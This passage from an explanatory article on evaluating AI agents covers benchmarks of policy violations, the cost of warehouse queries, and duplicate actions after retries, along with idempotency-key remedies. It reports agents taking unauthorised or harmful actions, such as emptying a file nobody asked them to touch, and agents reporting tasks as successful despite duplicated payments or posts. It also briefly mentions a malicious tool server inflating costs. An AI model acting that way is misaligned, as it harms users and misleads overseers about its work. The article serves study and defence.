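GPT-5 judged every run, including its own. The human review described earlier confirmed a similar share of its flags for all three agents, so GPT-5 does not seem to have wrongly flagged the other agents' runs more often than its own. But nobody reviewed the runs it passed, so it could still have missed more faults in its own runs, which would make its lead over the other two agents look larger than it is.

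Cao and colleagues checked the judge in two other ways. They reviewed 150 randomly chosen assessments by hand and confirmed 134. For faults that involved an unnecessary or forbidden action, they compared the agent's actions with the expected ones and found an extra action in about 90% of cases. The second check is weaker because an extra action may be harmless.

Even careful reviewers can apply a policy inconsistently. In one task, a customer asks to add insurance to an existing booking. In the published case notes, reviewers credit GPT-5 with correctly telling the customer that this is impossible. In a different run, they fault Mistral-Large-3 for saying that insurance is available only at the time of booking, because the policy contains no such restriction. The Mistral run had worse faults, so dropping this one would not change its verdict, but the verdict on a borderline run could depend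 on such details.

The same task exposed flaws in τ-bench. GPT-5 rightly refused to cancel or change the customer's ticket and offered a new booking for $186 instead. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The run received full marks because the database had not changed. If the agent had made the booking, τ-bench would have failed the run, because the task's author had not foreseen that solution.

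An operator who writes the expected final state for each task can make the same mistake. Reading a sample of failed runs helps show whether the agent reached a legitimate outcome that the test left out.

### Why the rates differ so much

SABench counts extra writes, while Cao and colleagues count almost entirely different things. τ-bench compares the whole database with the expected one, so a run that makes an extra booking normally fails and never reaches the gate. The gate therefore mostly catches false statements, ignored wishes and actions that broke the rules even though the final state was right. Of the 131 airline successes that the judge flagged, only 50 involved actions that broke policy, and some of those were just improper offers or unnecessary transfers to a human.

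A third method is to count the reads an agent should have made but didn't. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an agent reached the right final state without making a check the policy required. For example, an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, a customer says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the date. If the customer is honest, the result is correct.

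To find these near misses, a program turns the written policy into code that lists the facts needed for each change, then searches the run for an earlier call that returned those facts. On a corrected version of τ-bench's airline tasks, 8% to 17% of runs that changed a record were near misses, depending on the model. The program's results matched one researcher's labels on about 400 runs.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as what researchers count. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pairs each coding task with one test for success and another for a specific harm. In one task, a user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without duplicating them. An agent satisfies the request by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change. Four recent agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the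 tasks on average but caused the harm in 58% of all runs.

The researchers built the benchmark by having a model make small changes to ordinary tasks until an agent both succeeded and caused harm, then keeping the 150 best-rated results. The 58% is therefore how often newer agents cause harm on tasks that had already led older agents to cause it. It does confirm that agents that complete nearly every task can still cause harm along the way.

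| Test | What counts as a violation | Runs included | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABench, clear requests | A write that the user did not authorise | Runs that met the goal | 4.1% |
| SABench, all requests | The same, including any write before asking about an ambiguous request | Runs counted as meeting the goal | 12.8% |
| *Near-Miss* | A required check that the agent skipped before reaching the right final state | Runs that changed a record | 8–17% |
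| Cao and colleagues | Any failure on six questions about conduct | Runs that τ-bench passed | 27–78% |
| *VeriHarm-Bench* | A specific harm alongside a completed task | All runs, on tasks chosen because an agent had caused harm | 58% |

SABench's rate on clear requests is the closest guide for an operator worried about altered records, though a rate measured on the operator's own tasks and authorisation sets would be better. An operator whose agent talks to customers also needs something like the gate, because a false promise won't show up in a list of writes.

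None of these tests would catch path B in the warehouse. Cao and colleagues' efficiency axis would probably favour it, because that axis counts tool calls but not their cost.

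## Measuring what a correct run really cost

An operator who wants to catch path B has to measure each run in money, because the number of tool calls doesn't show how much they cost. The cost of a run includes what the model's provider charges, what the tools charge, and the cost of repairing anything the agent damaged. The operator adds these up over every run, including the failures, and divides the total by the number of tasks solved.

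### What to add up and what to divide by

The cost per solved task is

(*M* + *T* + *R*) / *S*,

where *M* is the total of the model charges, *T* the tool charges, *R* the cost of repairs and *S* the number of tasks solved. Dividing by the number of tasks tried would flatter an agent that fails cheaply.

Suppose the company in the warehouse example tests two agents on the same 100 questions. One always takes path A and the other path B, and each gets 80 answers right. The model costs 8 cents a run on path A and 5 cents on path B, which has fewer turns. Each agent also overwrites a colleague's saved report in two runs, and each report takes half an hour to restore, at $40 an hour.

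| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| Warehouse charges | $12.50 | $1,250.00 |
| Repairs | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Total | $60.50 | $1,295.00 |
| Cost per question tried | $0.61 | $12.95 |
| Cost per question solved | $0.76 | $16.19 |

An operator who looked only at the model provider's invoice would choose path B. Repairs are the largest cost on path A, but they don't appear on any invoice because the company's own staff make them.

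*Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) derives a similar measure for agents that turn questions into database queries. Its expected cost per valid query is *C*/*p*, where *C* is the cost of one attempt and *p* is the share of attempts that give a valid result. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs 1/*p* attempts on average, if every attempt has the same chance *p* of success. For path A, *C*/*p* is $0.605/0.8, or about 76 cents, the same figure as in the table.

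The formula is less reliable as a forecast than as a summary of money already spent. Retrying until success requires somebody to recognise each failure, and Eizaguirre and colleagues warn that a query returning the wrong number of rows can go unnoticed. The chance of success also differs between tasks. An agent that always solves one task and never solves another has a *p* of one half, so at $1 per attempt the formula gives $2 per solved task. But the first task costs $1 to solve, and the second stays unsolved however much is spent.

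### What the warehouse added to the cost of Argo-Bench

Argo-Bench's scores don't count spending, but Tomitsuka and colleagues reported it separately. They ran 14 models, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, and used BigQuery's list rate to price the data each run scanned. Over 9,869 runs, the agents scanned 986 TiB, which comes to $6,160 in warehouse fees. Model fees added $14,502, so the warehouse accounted for about 30% of the total, and the average run cost about $2.09. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that hosted the agents' sandboxes.

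The next table shows six of the models, each at the highest effort level tested. A task counts as solved if it scores at least 95 out of 100. The "both fees" column combines the published model fees, warehouse fees and success rates.

| Model | Tasks solved | Model fees per task tried | Warehouse fees per task tried | Warehouse fees per task solved | Both fees per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
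| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | $4.71 | $0.82 | $2.37 | $15.90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | $2.71 | $0.61 | $2.20 | $12.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | $0.49 | $0.60 | $2.43 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.6% | $0.42 | $1.31 | $7.42 | $9.80 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 13.8% | $4.89 | $1.63 | $11.77 | $47.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7.6% | $0.06 | $0.65 | $8.47 | $9.30 |

Model fees alone can be misleading. The warehouse accounted for 92% of GPT-6 Luna's cost, so a task listed at $0.06 cost about $0.70 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 costs nearly 80 times as much as Luna in model fees, about eight times as much with warehouse costs included, and less than twice as much when that total is divided by the number of solved tasks. For five of the 14 models, the warehouse cost more than the model.

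Muse Spark 1.3 spent $11.77 on the warehouse for each task it solved, more than five times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Muse Spark scanned about 2.7 times as much data per task and solved half as many tasks, and these two factors contributed roughly equally to the difference.

Much of the money went on failures. Tomitsuka and colleagues report the share of each model's warehouse spending that went on tasks scoring below 5 out of 100, a stricter definition of failure than missing the 95-point mark. The share was 9% for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6 Astra, 57% for Muse Spark 1.3, 69% for GPT-6 Luna and 84% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model.

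For the two strongest models, successful runs cost more on average than failed ones. Opus's solved tasks accounted for 56% of its warehouse spending, at about $1.32 per solved task compared with $0.55 per unsolved task. For Astra, the averages were about $1.19 and $0.39. A high cost is therefore a poor sign that a run has failed. It doesn't prove waste either, because the solved tasks may have needed more data. Identifying waste would require knowing the price of an economical solution to each task, which the published costs do not include.

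The ranking by cost per solved task also has weaknesses. Each model attempted each task once at a given effort level, and some models solved very few. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved three tasks at about $32 each, and one more success at the same total cost would have lowered that to about $24. Weak models also tend to solve the easier tasks, so Luna's $9.30 and Opus's $15.90 probably don't buy the same kind of work. A company that needed the harder tasks done could not get them from Luna by paying for more attempts at that price.

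An operator may also value partly correct work, since a forecast that misses the 95-point mark can still be useful. Opus fully solved barely a third of its tasks but averaged 59.5 points out of 100. Dividing the fees by points instead of solved tasks makes every model look cheaper, but GPT-6.1 Sol is still the cheapest of the 14.

### A limit on each query does not limit the run

Argo-Bench did have a safeguard against large scans. No query could read more than 20 GiB, a little over 2% of the warehouse. The arithmetic shows how little this restrained a whole run:

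1. There are 1,024 GiB in a TiB, so 20 GiB is about 0.0195 TiB.
2. At $6.25 per TiB, the largest permitted query costs about $0.122.
3. The most expensive run, by Muse Spark 1.3, cost $11.36.
4. Dividing $11.36 by $0.122 gives just over 93, so the agent must have sent at least 94 queries.

That run scanned about 1.8 TiB, roughly twice the size of the warehouse, though no query exceeded the limit. Nothing capped the number of queries. The benchmark stopped each run after 500 model turns, but an agent that sent one maximum-size query per turn could still have spent about $61 on a single task.

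Small queries add up too. Most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's queries read about 0.7 GB, cost less than half a cent each, and were far below the limit. But it averaged 197 model calls per task, and its warehouse bill came to $0.86 per task, slightly more than Opus's.

The same limit would have blocked the full scan on path B, which reads 2 TiB in one query. An agent could then still read the whole table by splitting the work into 103 or more smaller queries, for the same $12.50. This would arguably be harder to spot, since no single call in the log would be expensive. The cost record therefore has to keep a running total for each run as well as a price for each call.

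The average also hides runs like these. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's warehouse cost averaged $1.31 per task, but the median was only $0.42, because a minority of runs repeatedly scanned close to the limit. An operator who samples a few typical runs could easily miss the ones that make up most of the bill.

### Damage that no provider charges for

The cost of repairs is the hardest to estimate, because the operator has to decide what a mistake costs. The fraud tasks in Argo-Bench show one way to do this. Each ban has a review cost, usually $2. Banning an innocent customer also costs the profit the platform would have made from that customer, and missing a fraudster costs whatever the fraudster goes on to steal. In 18 of the 45 places where the benchmark uses this formula, it counts only a half or a tenth of the profit as lost after a wrong ban, because some customers appeal and get their accounts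 back.

A company could adapt this to other side effects. The cost of a duplicate payment request, for example, might include the time to find and cancel it, any bank fee, and an allowance for annoying the recipient. A rough estimate is better than leaving the line blank, which treats the damage as zero.

These costs can be much larger than the fees. In one Argo-Bench task, the agent has to cut $9.6 million from the $24 million a delivery platform spends on courier bonuses. The bonuses reduce the extra "surge" pay the platform has to offer at busy times, so cutting them in the wrong places is expensive. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both submitted plans that met the target.

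| Plan | Meets the $9.6 million target | Net saving in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | −$86,281 |
| The same percentage cut everywhere | Yes | $402,037 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | $3,089,763 |

Tomitsuka and colleagues note that a grader checking only whether a plan met the budget would have passed both models' plans. Argo-Bench scored Astra's plan 0 because the benchmark simulates each plan's consequences. A run costs an average of $3.32 in fees with one model and $5.53 with the other, so a company choosing on fees alone would save about $2 and give up more than $3 million.

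These savings come from a simulator with fixed assumptions about how couriers respond to pay, so they do not predict what a real platform would save. The example also fits the idea of a side effect only loosely, because the loss comes from the plan the agent returned, not from a tool call during the run. It does show why costs should still be counted after the run ends. Fees are usually the easiest costs to measure, and an operator can be tempted to count only those.

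### Correct queries at different prices

Argo-Bench mixes the cost of failure with the cost of success. Measuring how much correct work varies in price requires several correct answers to the same question. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay (2025) come close to this design in *Cost-Aware Text-to-SQL*. They gave six models the same 30 questions about a 230 GB copy of the Stack Overflow website and ran each resulting query on BigQuery with the cache turned off. The prompt described the tables but did not mention saving money.

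Five models answered all 30 questions correctly and the sixth, GPT-5.1, missed one. An output check would barely distinguish them, yet their average costs differed by a factor of 3.4.

| Model | Correct | Average data read | Median data read | Average cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 100% | 1.8 GB | 1.4 GB | $0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 2.0 GB | 1.6 GB | $0.013 |
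| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 100% | 2.2 GB | 1.3 GB | $0.014 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning | 100% | 2.4 GB | 1.3 GB | $0.015 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 3.5 GB | 1.2 GB | $0.022 |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.7% | 6.0 GB | 1.4 GB | $0.038 |

The medians are close, so the models read about the same amount of data on an ordinary question. A few large queries account for most of the difference between them. The largest, by GPT-5.1, read 36.6 GB to list the questions asked by users with a high reputation score. In one correct query, GPT-5.1 joined the questions to the users and selected every column, including the full text of each post.

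Running time barely predicted a query's cost. Its correlation with the amount of data read was 0.16, so it explained only 2.6% of the variation in cost. BigQuery spreads a large scan over many machines, so an expensive query can finish quickly. The length of the query was no better, with a correlation of 0.05. An operator who tunes an agent for speed, or who investigates only slow queries, will therefore miss much of the overspending.

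Deochake and Mukhopadhyay conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, write cheaper queries. These models read 44.5% less data on average than the others, and the gap was widest on complex questions. But the evidence that reasoning caused the difference is weaker than that average makes it seem. The two groups' medians differ by only 6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran without reasoning, wrote cheaper queries than two of the three reasoning models. The paper also acknowledges that the reasoning models were their makers' more capable products.

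One piece of supporting evidence conflicts with the paper's table. According to the text, reasoning models limited the dates in 89% of the queries where this would have saved money, compared with 67% for the other models. But the table lists 13 missing date filters out of 54 chances for each group, so both groups limited the dates about 76% of the time. Missing filters do not explain the models' cost ranking either. Gemini 3 Pro left out nine and GPT-5.1 only three, but GPT-5.1 cost more than twice as much. The cost of a missing filter depends on the database table being queried, so counting such mistakes is a weak substitute for measuring how much data the queries read.

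The pricing plan can also change which correct query is expensive. One query by Claude Sonnet 4.5 joined four tables and used 46,620 slot-seconds, a measure of processing capacity. That query raised the model's average from about 72 slot-seconds to 1,624, the highest of the six models. Sonnet 4.5 would rank second cheapest for a customer who pays for data scanned, but might well rank last for one who buys capacity.

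Each model in this study wrote one query per question, whereas an agent usually runs several. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) counted the queries that different systems sent to the database for the same 50 questions. The paper's own system and ReFoRCE each sent a median of 4 per question. APEX-SQL, which runs queries to test its guesses about the database's structure, sent a median of 18. Its warehouse bill would be 4.5 times as high only if all the queries read the same amount of data.

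Eizaguirre and colleagues argue that finding the lowest possible price for each question is not feasible, though it would be useful to know. A correct query can take many equivalent forms, the number of possible rewrites grows very quickly for complex questions, and the best form on one database system may be poor on another. They recommend treating a benchmark's reference query as a point of comparison, not as the ideal.

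An operator can do the same by comparing each run with the cheapest correct run so far for the same question. In the warehouse example, the cheapest run cost $0.125, so path B overspent by $12.375. This estimate is a lower bound on the waste, because it can only rise as the agent or a colleague finds cheaper queries.

Eizaguirre and colleagues also accept a correct result with extra columns, since dropping a column is cheaper than running the query again, but they multiply its score by the share of columns the user needed. A result with four needed columns and one extra would keep 80% of its score. This penalty is only loosely related to the result's price, because one column of long text can hold more data than all the others together.

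Their experiments provide less evidence about warehouse prices than the title suggests. On eight short questions, the cost per valid query ranged from $0.0044 for Gemini 3 Flash to $0.0388 for Claude Opus 4.5, but model fees account for most of that. They attribute GPT-4o's high cost, more than double Gemini 3 Flash's, to its lower accuracy. But GPT-4o was right 93% of the time, so its errors would raise its cost per valid query by only about 8%, and its higher fees must explain most of the gap.

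The effect of data growth matters more for a data warehouse. When the researchers enlarged a test database 100-fold, one of the queries took 13.3 times as long on the same computers. An agent that was cheap in a small trial can become expensive on the company's full records, even if its accuracy stays the same, because each failed attempt costs far more. The researchers' agent stops after its first full query, right or wrong, partly to avoid paying for a long series of attempts.

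### Loud failures and quiet overspending

The incidents that reach the news tend to be failures. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covers *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells the runaway agent's case in more detail, but its particulars are second-hand because it relies on the press coverage.

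According to Churchill, a financial-services company assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts and gave it direct permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent hit a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupting live transactions. No attacker was involved. Churchill's account gives no sign that the agent finished the reconciliation, so this was not a case of a correct answer with a hidden cost.

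The figures fit the pattern of the Argo-Bench limit. At about $50,000 for more than 15,000 calls, the average call cost at most about $3.33, so a limit of $5 per call would not have stopped it. The $50,000 covers only the charges. The disrupted transactions count as repairs, and nobody has published a figure for them.

This failure was easy to notice because a tool returned an error, the calls came at more than four a second, and other people's transactions stopped working. Path B would show no such signs, since every total would be correct and every call would succeed. At 1,000 questions a day, it would cost the company $12,375 a day more than path A, and the extra spending would pass $50,000 in just over four days. The company might not notice until someone compared the monthly invoice with an earlier one, and if the agent had taken path B from its first day, there would be no cheaper month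 to compare it with.

Collections of incidents therefore probably overstate the share of overspending that comes from agents stuck in loops. Attackers can also cause overspending deliberately. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Max Tokens* that a malicious tool server could raise the cost of a query up to 658-fold while the agent still completed its task.

An alarm for errors or unusual speed could catch a case like the accounting agent's, but it would miss path B. To find overspending that triggers no alarm, an operator has to group the runs that passed by the kind of question they answered and inspect the most expensive in each group first. If all the runs in a group cost about the same, the operator should still try a cheaper query by hand, because an agent that always scans the whole table will have no cheap runs to compare against.

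## Making sure a retried action happens only once

Agents can also cause harm by repeating a call that has already worked. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $40 and, after 30 seconds, gets a timeout error, which means only that no reply arrived in time. If the service never received the request, the agent has to send it again or the invoice stays unpaid. But if the service charged the customer and the reply got lost, a second request charges them another $40.

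Li built LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services, to find out whether improving the model, the software around it, or the service best prevents a duplicate charge.

### What a timeout can hide

Li distinguishes five things that may have happened to a request.

| What happened | What the agent sees | What an immediate look-up finds |
|---|---|---|
| Never executed | Timeout or server error | Nothing |
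| Executed, but the reply got lost | Timeout or server error | The charge, if the list is up to date |
| Still in flight | Timeout | Nothing yet |
| Partly done | Timeout on a batch of records | Some of the records |
| Done twice | Success | Two charges, though the agent has no reason to look |

A request is in flight when the agent has sent it but the service has not acted on it yet, perhaps because the request is waiting in a queue. A service may act twice on a request if the network receives no confirmation that it arrived and delivers it again.

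The first three outcomes can produce the same timeout, from which the agent learns only that it didn't get a response in time. Looking up the customer's charges can reveal one that went through, but an empty list could mean either that the request will never execute or that it is still on its way.

### Why looking first is not enough

The table below shows what happens to the $40 charge when the service acts on the first request 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the standard delay in LIMBO. The other times are invented. An *idempotency key* is a label sent with a request so that the service carries out that request at most once.

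| Seconds | Service without keys | Same key on both requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent requests the charge | Agent requests the charge with key K |
| 30 | Agent gets a timeout | Agent gets a timeout |
| 35 | Agent lists the charges and finds none | Agent lists the charges and finds none |
| 40 | Agent sends the request again; service takes $40 | Agent sends the request again with key K; service takes $40 |
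| 90 | Service acts on the first request and takes another $40 | Service recognises key K and takes nothing |
| Total taken | $80 | $40 |

Without a key, the agent pays twice even though it checked before retrying. One of the LIMBO runs produced a similar duplicate. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on a simulated LinkedIn, got a timeout, listed the recent posts and published again. It listed the posts once more, finished the other steps and reported the task as completed. The first post then appeared too, so the announcement was published twice.

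Li proves that no better way of looking can solve this for an action that is not idempotent and that the service accepts without a key. The proof compares two possible worlds:

1. In one world the request never executes. In the other it executes after a delay. The agent gets the same timeout in both.
2. Suppose the agent follows a policy that always completes the task within some time *T* of the timeout in the first world. It can do that only by sending the request again.
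3. Let the delay in the second world be longer than *T* plus the time new records take to show up in a look-up. Every look-up the agent makes before sending again then gives the same result in both worlds.
4. A policy based only on what the agent observes must therefore send the request again in the second world too. The first request later executes as well, so the action happens twice.

The agent could avoid duplicates by never retrying, but that would leave the task undone if the original request never took effect. Waiting solves the problem only if the service has a known time limit after which an old request can no longer execute. The agent can then wait for that limit plus the look-up delay, check for the action, and safely retry if it finds no record of it.

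An agent can easily check too soon whether a charge went through. Suppose its request times out after 30 seconds, and new charges take two minutes to appear in the list. The agent waits two minutes after the timeout, so it checks 150 seconds after the first request. The charge went through at 90 seconds but will not appear until 210 seconds, so the agent finds nothing and charges the customer again. In the main experiment, 123 agents waited at least a minute before resending a request that was in flight, and all of them caused a duplicate. Nearly all were using look-ups with a delay like this.

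### Why one key is enough

In Li's second proof, the agent sends the same key with every attempt and keeps trying until the service acknowledges the request. Every copy of the request carries that key, including any still in flight or delivered again by the network, so at most one copy takes effect. At least one copy takes effect because the agent doesn't stop until it gets an acknowledgement, so the action happens exactly once.

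The proof assumes that the service executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The first attempt must also carry the key. In the timeline, adding a key only at 40 seconds would not help, because the service could not match it to the request made at 0 seconds.

### How often agents duplicate an action

Li tested nine models over 25,930 runs, in a minimal agent loop and in three existing agent programs (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and Codex CLI). The tasks included billing several customers and announcing a software release on two platforms. LIMBO injected each fault at the service, so the same fault occurred at the same point for every model. An effect ledger recorded what the services did.

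The next table shows how often an action happened too many times in the minimal loop. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned runs.

| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Executed, but the agent got a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Executed, but the agent got a server error | 8% | 47% |
| Still in flight | 56% | 70–71% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

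Frontier models handle a lost reply well because they usually check whether the action went through before retrying. The same habit causes duplicates when the request is still pending, because the check finds nothing and the model retries. GPT-6 Astra did best in that case, with duplicates in 25% of runs. In one published run, it asked a person for help instead of posting again.

When a request is delivered twice, the rate of duplicate actions hardly differs between models because no error prompts the agent to check. Only an idempotency key on the first request, or a naturally idempotent action, prevents the duplicate.

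These differences suggest that operators should focus on the choice of model where a look-up could show whether the first attempt had worked, and on the service's rules where it could not. The model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates in the first case, and the rules accounted for 81% in the second. Li split the analysis this way after planning the study, so the exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern. The agent program made little difference, with duplicate rates of 27% to 30% in the three existing programs and 26% in the minimal loop.

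Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% where a look-up could help, and from 58% to 71% for requests in flight. The sentence is easy to add, but even with it most in-flight requests led to duplicates.

Changing the services had a much larger effect. Li repeated part of the experiment with four models after making every non-idempotent action accept an optional idempotency key. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for requests in flight and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice.

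The remaining duplicates came from how agents used the keys. None of the 432 retries that resent an in-flight request with its original key caused a duplicate. In 56 cases, the agent had left the key off the first attempt, and 68% of those retries caused duplicates. In two other cases, the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both retries caused duplicates.

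LIMBO deliberately caused a fault in every run behind these rates, so the rates measure what agents do after a fault, not how often real services lose, delay or repeat requests. If one request in 1,000 landed late, an agent making 10,000 payments a day would make about six duplicate payments a day at the frontier models' average rate of 56%. The one in 1,000 is hypothetical, and an operator needs the service's own records to find the real figure.

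### Waiting, or asking a person

Li also tested software that intercepts a retry, waits for a set time, looks for the original action and lets the retry through only if it finds nothing. The first request always took effect after 90 seconds in one version of the test, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The table shows how often each required action happened exactly once.

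| Approach | 90-second delay | Variable delay | Average run time with variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Software waits 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Software waits 2 minutes | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Software waits 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Software waits 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every action, attached by software | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

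Waiting two minutes did slightly better than keys when the delay was short and fixed, but when the delay varied, even waiting an hour did worse than keys and took over 30 times as long. Li chose the range of delays, so success rates could be quite different with a real service. Waiting is a good option only if the service's documentation states a short limit.

When no look-up existed, frontier models asked the simulated on-call operator in 87% of the runs where an action had fully or partly executed, or would execute late. They duplicated 13% of actions, compared with 28% when an up-to-date look-up was available and 31% when the look-up lagged. An unreliable look-up can therefore be worse than none, because agents trust it and don't ask the operator. LIMBO's operator always told the truth and answered within 15 simulated minutes. A real employee might check the same incomplete list as the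 agent and reach the same wrong conclusion, so the employee needs access to the service's record of pending requests.

### Duplicates that the agent reports as success

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. In many of these runs the agent probably had no sign of a problem, since the second copy came from the network or arrived after the run ended. So neither a confident final report nor an empty list of uncertain actions is evidence that each action happened only once.

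Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the service still charged the customer twice. The refund is also another action that can time out or go wrong. For example, LIMBO's grader checks whether an agent that was told to refund a duplicate refunded the original charge instead.

### Software that checks or retries for the agent

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put the check in a wrapper, software that sits between the agent and its tools. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and tests whether the intended result exists:

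- If it does, the wrapper reports success without retrying.
- If the state is unclear, the wrapper checks again.
- If the result is missing, the wrapper sends the request again with the same key.

The test has to check the details of the result as well as whether the record exists, because a half-finished write may leave an invoice record without its amount.

They compared the wrapper with plain retrying in 300 runs, using one small Gemini model and two simulated tasks. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. All the account activation runs with the wrapper at that level still counted as successful, so the success test evidently passed some runs with duplicates.

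A separate comparison on the account task suggests the check helped more than the retry. Plain retrying caused duplicates in about 42% of runs, checking before retrying in 28%, and checking without retrying in 20%. The comparison did not measure how much the keys contributed.

Li tested a similar wrapper with four stronger models, and it helped much less. The weakest model's exactly-once success rate rose from 59% to 62%, and the other three changed by at most one percentage point. One likely reason is that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues instructed their baseline agent to retry without checking, whereas stronger models usually check unprompted. The wrapper also relies on a look-up, which can't detect a request that is still in progress.

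Such software can even make a careful model less careful. Li gave GPT-6 Sol a more elaborate safeguard and told it that the safeguard would check before any identical retry. The model then asked a person in only 3% of runs with a request in flight, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. A better design tells the model that the outcome is unknown, without promising to resolve it.

Silent automatic retries are even worse. Many software libraries resend a request after a timeout without notifying the calling program. When Li added this feature to LIMBO, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The software had already made the duplicate by the time the model could have checked for one.

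Silent retries would nevertheless score better on most measures of efficiency. Runs with them averaged 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7 and took 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7. The three strongest models still completed every task, so a test of completion would not have detected the extra charges and messages.

An operator may have these retries switched on without knowing it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) lists several agent frameworks with ready-made retry features. LangChain, for example, offers one for failed tools, and a plug-in for Google's agent kit retries a failed tool up to three times. The plug-in gives the model guidance on each retry, so its retries aren't silent, but they can still repeat a payment.

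### What real services guarantee

Services differ in how they treat keys. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company returns an error if a request repeats a key with different details. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and a request that reuses a deleted key counts as new. An agent that resumes a failed job two days later could therefore charge the customer again even with the right key. Amazon Pay keeps keys indefinitely.

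Version 1 of Stripe's interface also saves errors. If the first attempt starts and then fails with a server error, every retry with that key returns the same error. This prevents a second charge, but an agent that keeps retrying until it succeeds will never finish. Version 2 instead tries to complete the failed work on a retry.

*UndoBench* provides independent evidence that keys help only where services honour them. In tests with two commercial models, the software attached a key to every write, but only three of the 12 services honoured keys. After a lost reply, agents recovered in 33% of the tasks they could normally do, compared with 21% for plain retrying. When the researchers made all 12 services honour keys, the agents' recovery rate rose to 97%.

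In the same benchmark, keys on separate calls did not repair a job that stopped halfway. On four interrupted multi-step tasks, plain retrying and keys both recovered in 0% of cases. Checking first recovered in 26%, all on a single task where the agent could see how far the work had got. On another task, checking first failed because the interrupted operation left a lock file that nothing removed.

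### A procedure for retries

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a rule that covers most cases. A retry is justified if it carries the original request's valid key, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and cannot take effect later. A look-up that finds nothing is not enough proof on its own.

1. **Decide which calls need keys.** Payments, emails, posts, new tickets and deployments all do, because each repeat adds something. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" does not, because it is idempotent. The list of tool effects should already record this.

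2. **Have software attach the keys.** In RetryBench, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the correct key in all 40 trials when the prompt contained no other. When the prompt also included an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it chose correctly in only 10 of 40. Two stronger models made no mistakes, but software can avoid the problem for every model by storing the key before the first attempt and replacing whatever key the model supplies on a retry.

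3. **Make one key for each intended action.** Pan and Hou compute keys from chosen input fields and by default return the earlier result for any match within 24 hours. This stops accidental repeats, but if a customer really wants two identical orders in a day, the second may never happen. The wrapper described above also includes the time period in its keys, so software that recomputed a key later could get a different one. A random key, created when the agent first plans the action and stored with it, avoids both problems.

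4. **Turn off automatic retries for writes without keys.** AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guideline from Amazon's cloud business, explains that it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once or at least once, but harder to perform it exactly once. Without a key, the operator has to choose between the two simpler options. A code example from AWS chooses "at most once" for a card payment and switches off its retries, while leaving them on for a customer record that is safe to write twice.

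5. **After a timeout, follow the first row below that applies.**

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The first request had a key that is still valid | Send the identical request again with the same key |
| A look-up shows that the action happened | Don't retry |
| The service has a short, documented time limit for old requests | Wait for the limit plus the look-up delay, counted from when the agent sent the request; then look again and retry only if nothing is there |
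| None of these | Ask a person who can see the service's own records, or report the outcome as unknown |

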